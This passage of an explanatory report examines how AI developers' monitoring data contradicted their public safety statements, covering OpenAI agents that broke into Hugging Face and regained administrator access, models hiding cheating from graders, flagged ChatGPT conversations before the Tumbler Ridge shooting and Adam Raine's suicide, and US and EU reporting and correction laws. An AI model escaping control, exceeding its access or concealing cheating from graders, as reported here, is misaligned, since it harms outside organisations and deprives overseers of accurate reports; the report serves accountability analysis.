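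The claim of robust monitoring is partly right. OpenAI's security tools raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and people investigated each time. The June failure came after detection, when staff decided to let the evaluation continue. But there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. "Robust" is a vague term, but it is hard to reconcile with an attack that ended six days before the next alert.

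According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claimed that it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August report, however, OpenAI says that its own tool raised the alarm on 19 July and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. This difference affects how one judges the monitoring, but less than it might appear to, because the 19 July alert concerned new activity inside OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could confirm the link with the earlier attack only after Hugging Face replied. If OpenAI did tell anyone that it first learned of a loss of control in mid-July, its own entries for late May and 27 June would contradict that.

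Two other OpenAI statements are more accurate than they first appear. OpenAI said the incident had no impact on its customer data, while Hugging Face reported access to five customer datasets. Both can be true, because the datasets belonged to Hugging Face's customers, and OpenAI's report describes agents taking private data from that platform. OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved also holds up, though readers needed more context. The August report says that a model from the same family as Astra, with different final training, regained administrator access to the internal server on 19 July, which a customer waiting for Astra would probably have wanted to know.

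OpenAI also argues that the attack is weak evidence about the products it sells, because the agents ran without the usual safeguards. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, models in ExploitGym attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each session tested. These results support OpenAI's claim about its products but not its assurances about research, where it had deliberately left those protections out.

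The gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 could fit any of the four kinds of contradiction, or none. If OpenAI presented 27 as a complete count when it already knew of more, the statement was false. If it found the others later, the figure was honest when given but became outdated. OpenAI may have published only the incidents that affected outsiders, which would mislead readers unless it explained the selection. If it had not yet searched all its records, it had no basis for giving a total. The two counts may also use different definitions, since an agent that reaches a forbidden web page and an agent that takes over a server could both count as a loss of control. In the reply that Smalley quotes, OpenAI does not address either figure. A list of every incident, with the dates OpenAI discovered it and told the public, would resolve most of these questions. The state alleges that OpenAI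 has refused to provide the details needed to make one.

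## Chatbot conversations that were flagged before people were harmed

OpenAI's software also flags the public's conversations with ChatGPT, and several lawsuits concern users whose messages it flagged before somebody died. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits against AI companies before September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most of the suits concerned ChatGPT. Bereaved families mainly accuse OpenAI of failing to act on a warning, while state attorneys general accuse it of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise.

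### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The company described these events in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

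Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company says it found this account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to Chiang (2026) in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. About two dozen other people were injured.

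O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days later, after a meeting with Canadian ministers. She said that, based on what OpenAI could see in June 2025, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. She wrote that under the more flexible criteria OpenAI had since adopted, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement".

The letter says OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of the change probably came before the shooting. If so, rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria might have turned up Van Rootselaar's. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone did this, or whether the software had flagged the second account.

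The first lawsuit came in March, when the parents of a girl whom the shooter had critically wounded sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that it had "specific knowledge" of an attack being planned, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In late April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police. The following week, families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). People who had been at the school filed thirty more on 2 September, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

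British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused the new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the US court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws, and because the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The police and medical files presumably are, but the records of OpenAI's own review are more likely to be in California. Days later, the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

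### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

The two sides agree that OpenAI's software flagged the account, that people reviewed it and that nobody called the police. They disagree about what happened during the review.

| Question | OpenAI's account | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| What did the software flag? | A violation of the usage policy | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
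| What did the reviewers conclude? | They found no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold | They found a credible threat to real people and urged OpenAI to call the police |
| Who decided not to call? | Public-relations staff took no part | The global affairs team overruled the reviewers, and Altman ratified the decision |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI learned of it after the shooting | OpenAI failed to act when the shooter opened it |

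The claim about the global affairs team first appeared in the September complaints. The team handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision, but only "on information and belief". The plaintiffs have not named Lehane as a defendant.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public-relations considerations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether any investigator recommended calling the police.

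The two accounts of the reviewers' conclusion may conflict less than they seem to. The plaintiffs say the reviewers found a credible threat, and OpenAI says it did not find planning that was both credible and imminent. Reviewers could have believed the threat without expecting an attack soon. O'Leary's letter would then be literally true, but it would have omitted that OpenAI staff wanted to call the police, which a minister deciding how to regulate the company would surely have wanted to know. If the reviewers did not recommend calling the police, the central allegation in the September complaints fails. The reviewers' notes from June 2025 would probably settle the question.

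The case also shows how little a published policy can reveal. In April 2026, OpenAI promised to report "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it could have used almost the same words under its old criteria. No outsider could have told from those words that an account like Van Rootselaar's would not meet the threshold for reporting in 2025 but would in 2026.

### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

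Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their claim to allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, according to the plaintiffs' summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025).

The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But the system gave the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, a score of 0%.

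These scores suggest that judging messages one at a time was the wrong approach. With a threshold of 90%, the system would have escalated 23 messages for review and ignored the other 354. Even a very low threshold would have missed the final photograph. But anyone counting Adam's flagged messages each week would have seen them increase roughly tenfold in four months. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for patterns like this and that it never stopped any of Adam's conversations.

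The figures don't show whether anyone at OpenAI read a flagged message. The complaint says the company's systems tracked the conversations in real time, but the passage giving the scores doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained them. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* describes the scores as part of an analysis of how OpenAI's risk assessments performed. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the family's copy of the chats through it. The scores would then show what the software could detect, which is weaker evidence than flags OpenAI logged at the time.

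OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his recurring suicidal thoughts began years before he started using it. Both points are relevant to whether acting on the flags would have saved him, but neither explains what OpenAI did with them.

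The complaint also compares OpenAI's safety tests with how people use ChatGPT. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a self-harm test that asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in longer conversations. On the day the parents first sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and that it had learned this over time. The parents argue that the company had been hiding a known flaw.

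The strength of that argument depends on when OpenAI learned about the problem. If staff had seen safeguards failing in long conversations while Adam was still alive, the company was withholding a warning that his family could have used, but if the pattern became clear only afterwards, OpenAI's earlier confidence was mistaken but honest. The 73.5% figure doesn't show when OpenAI learned this, and it probably isn't the success rate in ordinary use. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that OpenAI's structured tests concentrate on especially difficult or high-risk situations.

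### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

That post, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, also estimates from real traffic that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

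The figure shows that OpenAI knew, by October 2025 at the latest, that very large numbers of people at risk of suicide were using its product. OpenAI can't plausibly claim it had no reason to expect a case like Adam's. But it published the estimate voluntarily, which makes it harder to accuse the company of concealing the scale of the problem after that date.

The figure does not mean that 1.2 million people were about to attempt suicide, or that ChatGPT had made them suicidal. OpenAI notes that emotional distress exists in every society, and some people presumably turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, since many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

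The estimate could also be far off, because small error rates can greatly change the count when a behaviour is this rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who showed no such signs, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. Missed cases would make the true number higher. OpenAI called the figure an initial estimate that might change materially, and acknowledged that its system had to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

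The main limitation of the 0.15% figure is that it doesn't measure how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI estimated that its recent changes had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish the rate before or after the changes. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, its new model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary traffic. If 1% of those 1.2 million people received a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI must have estimated the real rate to calculate a 65% reduction, and that number would be far more useful for judging a claim that ChatGPT is safe.

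### The states' claims of deception

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's parental-control policy, followed by the words "Not so," according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

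The Florida Attorney General's office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT while "concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings". The table matches the company's main public claims with what the office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges it knew.

| What OpenAI told the public | What Florida says OpenAI knew | Florida's evidence |
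|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | It cut GPT-4o's safety testing from months to a week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted longer | Press reports and former employees |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Children under 13 were using it without their parents' consent | Widespread press coverage |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health | Americans were relying on it for medical decisions | A study that found AI gave some users misleading advice |
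| ChatGPT is a safe product in general | Its models might advise users on committing crimes | OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 |

Florida's evidence that OpenAI knew of the risks is uneven. The technical report proves that OpenAI knew its models could give criminal advice, but OpenAI published the report itself, so it is hard to argue that the company concealed the risk from everyone. The state could reply that parents who see an advertisement don't read technical reports. The complaint also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that is very weak evidence of whether a particular chatbot was safe for a teenager ten years later.

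The allegations about testing are more useful because OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute them. Florida says OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team studying how to control advanced AI but delivered only 1% to 2%. An investigator could check those percentages, unlike the word "safe", against records of how the company used its computers.

Florida's complaint relies much less on OpenAI's production monitoring. The dangerous conversations it describes come mostly from other lawsuits and from journalists. Florida says it has personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements, and makes its other allegations on information and belief. To show that OpenAI's monitoring data contradicted its advertising, the state would need to learn how often the company's systems detected dangerous answers when the advertisements ran, and who saw those results.

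OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to its safety work and saying "we're committed to getting this right", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately in their own courts, but share lawyers and use long identical passages in their complaints. Nagle (2026) reports in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* that they all allege OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety.

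According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states object to specific assurances, including the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and the pledge of computing power. They cite warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders against these assurances, and say the warnings should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers. They also cite what OpenAI has admitted about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa has added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A second group of claims accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

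The states may find it easier to support an allegation that a claim was unfounded than one that OpenAI knew it was false. They could try to show that OpenAI lacked adequate evidence for saying ChatGPT was suitable for 13-year-olds, even if no record directly contradicted the claim. Monitoring data could then help OpenAI if the company had checked how ChatGPT treated younger users and found good results. Including Florida's case, nine state courts may now judge many of the same statements, and they could reach different conclusions.

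### False alarms and privacy

The conversation that should have worried somebody is easy to find after a shooting, but hard to pick out beforehand from the many similar ones. Suppose that 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would produce 720 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones. If reviewers then misjudged just 1% of the false alarms, the police would receive about 800 reports a week about harmless people, more than they would receive about real attackers. All of these figures are invented, but any search for something this rare has the same problem.

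The number of self-harm conversations makes them hard to review. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers also can't safely dismiss everything that looks like fiction. When ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam Raine's questions, he said he was building a character, and it answered.

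Lowering the threshold for calling the police would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but it would also send officers to the homes of people who were venting or writing a novel. O'Leary says OpenAI has to weigh public safety against the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

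Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, draws the opposite conclusion. He wants laws that require companies to report violent threats because, he told Bond, only those who profit from the safety systems now examine them. A reporting law would leave companies less discretion, but somebody would still have to decide which threats were serious, and a company facing penalties for failing to report would probably report many more harmless users.

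OpenAI also faces a proposed class action from two users who allege that it misled them about how private ChatGPT is, because "strangers" at other firms review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Like the claims about OpenAI's safety promises, this one alleges deception. OpenAI could use its review logs to show the Tumbler Ridge families that it takes threats seriously, and these users could use the same logs to show how many private conversations other people have read. Those totals could become public even if a court seals the transcripts.

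## Duties to correct, warn and report

No general rule of US law makes a company correct a public statement when its own records turn out to contradict it. Narrower rules can effectively require a correction, depending on who relied on the statement and how much the company knew. Some penalise even an honest mistake, while others apply only to conduct close to fraud. Several rely on constructive knowledge, meaning facts the law treats a company as knowing because it should have found them out.

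### Claims to consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most companies that sell to the public. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or knew the claim was wrong.

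The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Under its 1984 statement on advertising substantiation, the evidence needed depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do and how much testing would cost. A company that mentions a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", must have it. An unsupported claim breaks the rule even if it later turns out to be true. A developer that advertised a model as honest without any data on its honesty couldn't defend itself by testing the model afterwards.

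This rule often doesn't cover vague praise. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also object to the general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", according to Bernard and Hendrix, but a court might dismiss that claim as ordinary sales talk. Specific figures are riskier. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. A year earlier, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

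The FTC usually responds to a first offence with an order rather than a fine. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. An order can also require a correction. In 1977, a federal appeals court upheld one requiring Listerine's maker to advertise that the mouthwash would not prevent colds. Under this law, a company has no duty to correct its statements until a regulator wins such an order at the end of a case.

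States have similar laws, and many allow fines for a first violation. California's false advertising law covers claims that a company should have known, with reasonable care, were misleading. The California Attorney General instead sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, which requires no proof of intent. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each brochure or advertisement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

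The reasonable-basis rule depends mostly on what the company knew when it made the claim. If good tests supported an advertisement at launch and the logs contradicted it two months later, the launch was still lawful, and the company doesn't have to announce the new data. But running the advertisement again is a new claim, and a regulator would probably treat leaving a web page online the same way.

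### Warnings to users

Product liability law lets people injured by a product sue its maker or seller. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of US case law, treats a product as defective if the seller left out a reasonable warning that could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The injured person must show that the missing warning contributed to the injury, but not that the seller knew of the risk. The seller then pays damages, which many states don't cap.

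The Restatement also describes a duty to warn after a sale. A seller can be liable for staying silent if all of these conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

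Not every state recognises a duty to warn after sale, and those that do generally require a warning within a reasonable time rather than by a set date. A toaster manufacturer can often argue that it doesn't know who owns its toasters, but an AI developer with user accounts can notify every customer the same day. A dispute is therefore more likely to be about how serious the risk is and whether the developer should have known about it, and logs it never read could count against it on the second question. A developer that runs its model on its own computers also arguably supplies the product anew every day, in which case the ordinary duty to warn would apply throughout.

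Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. The EU has settled the question in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

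### Statements to investors

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, bans anyone from making false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including private companies' shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule also bans half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates SEC Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that publishes nothing about its agents escaping from tests therefore doesn't violate this part of the rule. The developer could violate it by describing a few escapes to investors and falsely implying that there were no others.

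Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove that the company intended to deceive them, though lower courts generally accept recklessness as well. An obscure log entry that contradicts the company's statement may not be enough, but an email showing that an executive read the log before approving the statement would be strong evidence.

Securities law also comes closest to imposing a duty to correct. Many courts require a company to correct a factual statement if the company learns that it was false when made and investors still rely on it. Courts are more divided about statements that were accurate when made but later became outdated. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago accepted a duty to correct but rejected a duty to update. An investigator would therefore need to know whether a model's published failure rate was wrong when published or the actual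 rate rose later.

The rules become much stricter when a company lists its shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares covered by a registration statement can sue if it contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. The company is liable however careful it was, but directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion may be misleading under Section 11 if the company omits important facts about its basis. For example, "We believe our safeguards are effective" could mislead investors if the company had never looked at its monitoring results.

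A developer preparing to list its shares has a strong reason to search its telemetry first, because buyers who sue won't have to prove that anyone had read it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also act over careless statements in the sale of securities. In January 2025 it settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, which had said its AI system for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking, although people were helping with most orders.

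### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 deals directly with AI safety statements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law provides a way to report critical safety incidents and a civil penalty for noncompliance. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes further duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

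*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. Both bans exempt any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

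That exception requires a developer to have acted both in good faith and reasonably. An executive who sincerely repeated a reassuring figure without asking anyone to check it acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. The reasonableness requirement makes the exception resemble constructive knowledge, since a court would have to consider what a reasonable developer would have looked at before making the statement. The exception also protects a developer that relied on a well-run test and was later proved wrong.

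The narrow definition of "catastrophic risk" greatly limits the ban. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The ban could well cover a false claim about monitoring agents for signs of escape, but it usually wouldn't cover one about how often a chatbot invents facts or encourages self-harm.

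SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
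- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers that learn more after reporting may amend their report but don't have to. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public-records law, though the state must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. The public can also report incidents, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

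The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents and obey the ban on false statements. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm, added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

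Those changes mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack injured nobody and presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which left only the category for deception. OpenAI's models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but that category would also have required showing a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reported that the law also didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

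In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have qualified. Developers must already report whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so the more important change is probably that an incident could qualify without anyone being hurt. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

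SB 53 doesn't require developers to correct an old statement or revise a system card when monitoring data contradicts it. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so one could contain newer and worse figures than the public card. A large developer can, however, commit to corrections in its published framework. If it promises to correct figures within 30 days, missing that deadline is a violation, because the law penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

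### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely copy California's definitions and its bans on false statements, including the good-faith exception. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law doesn't require large developers to publish a framework or hire independent auditors until 2028.

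The EU AI Act's incident rule applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A single death or serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 adds specific deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties.

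| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
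| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

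New York's law, as published by the State Senate, leaves less room for delay than California's. A Californian developer might argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation ends. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period can start once the developer learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test. That period could therefore start when a reviewer reads an alarming transcript, even if the reviewer fails to see its importance. But a developer probably hasn't "learned" facts from a log that no employee has opened, so neither the New York nor the Illinois law clearly covers unread telemetry.

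The EU also comes closer to requiring corrections. Providers must keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date, along with the information they give to businesses that build on their models. Under the code, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for considering those risks acceptable. But these documents go to the authorities or to business customers, so the public may still see the old figure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches.

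### The Cruise robotaxi collision

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, is an example of a company whose records contradicted what it told regulators. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misread the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

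The car's video and data recorded all of this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next morning. In those meetings, staff tried to play the full video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The company was focused on showing that a human driver had caused the original collision.

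Cruise also had to file a written crash report with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, within a day. That report and a follow-up both left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The financial penalties came later:

- In June 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500 for misleading it by omission.
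- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

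Cruise's press statements had also left out the dragging, but these three payments concerned what it told the government. The prosecutors' case was unusually strong because NHTSA required a crash report by a fixed date and Cruise already had the video. No comparable US rule requires an AI developer to report every serious injury involving its chatbot. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting killed and injured too few people to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

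### A failure rate twice the published one

Suppose a large developer sells a chatbot in the US and the EU and publishes its system card on 1 March 2027. According to the card, the model gives unsafe advice in 5 of every 1,000 conversations about medicines, and the developer repeats this figure in advertisements. On 1 June, its production monitoring shows a rate of 10 in 1,000. Staff rule out a measurement error and know of nobody who has been harmed.

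| Rules | What the developer must do | By when | Must it correct the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection | Stop advertising the old figure | Immediately | No |
| US product liability | Warn users, if the conditions for a warning after sale hold | Within a reasonable time | No, though users may need a separate warning |
| Rule 10b-5 | Avoid misleading investors with the old figure | Before its next statement to them | In many courts, if the figure was wrong from the start and is material |
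| Section 11, if it is listing shares | Make sure the registration statement is accurate | The date the statement takes effect | No, only the registration statement |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Nothing | No deadline | No |
| EU AI Act | Update its technical documentation and the information for business customers | No fixed date | No, only those documents |

The developer's duty depends largely on why the rate doubled. If the March figure came from careful tests and an update in May made the model worse, the developer had a reasonable basis for its original claim, and many courts would not require it to update investors. If somebody copied the wrong number into the card, the claim was false from the start. The duty to correct could then apply under Rule 10b-5 if investors would care about a difference of 5 in 1,000. They might if most of the company's revenue came from hospitals.

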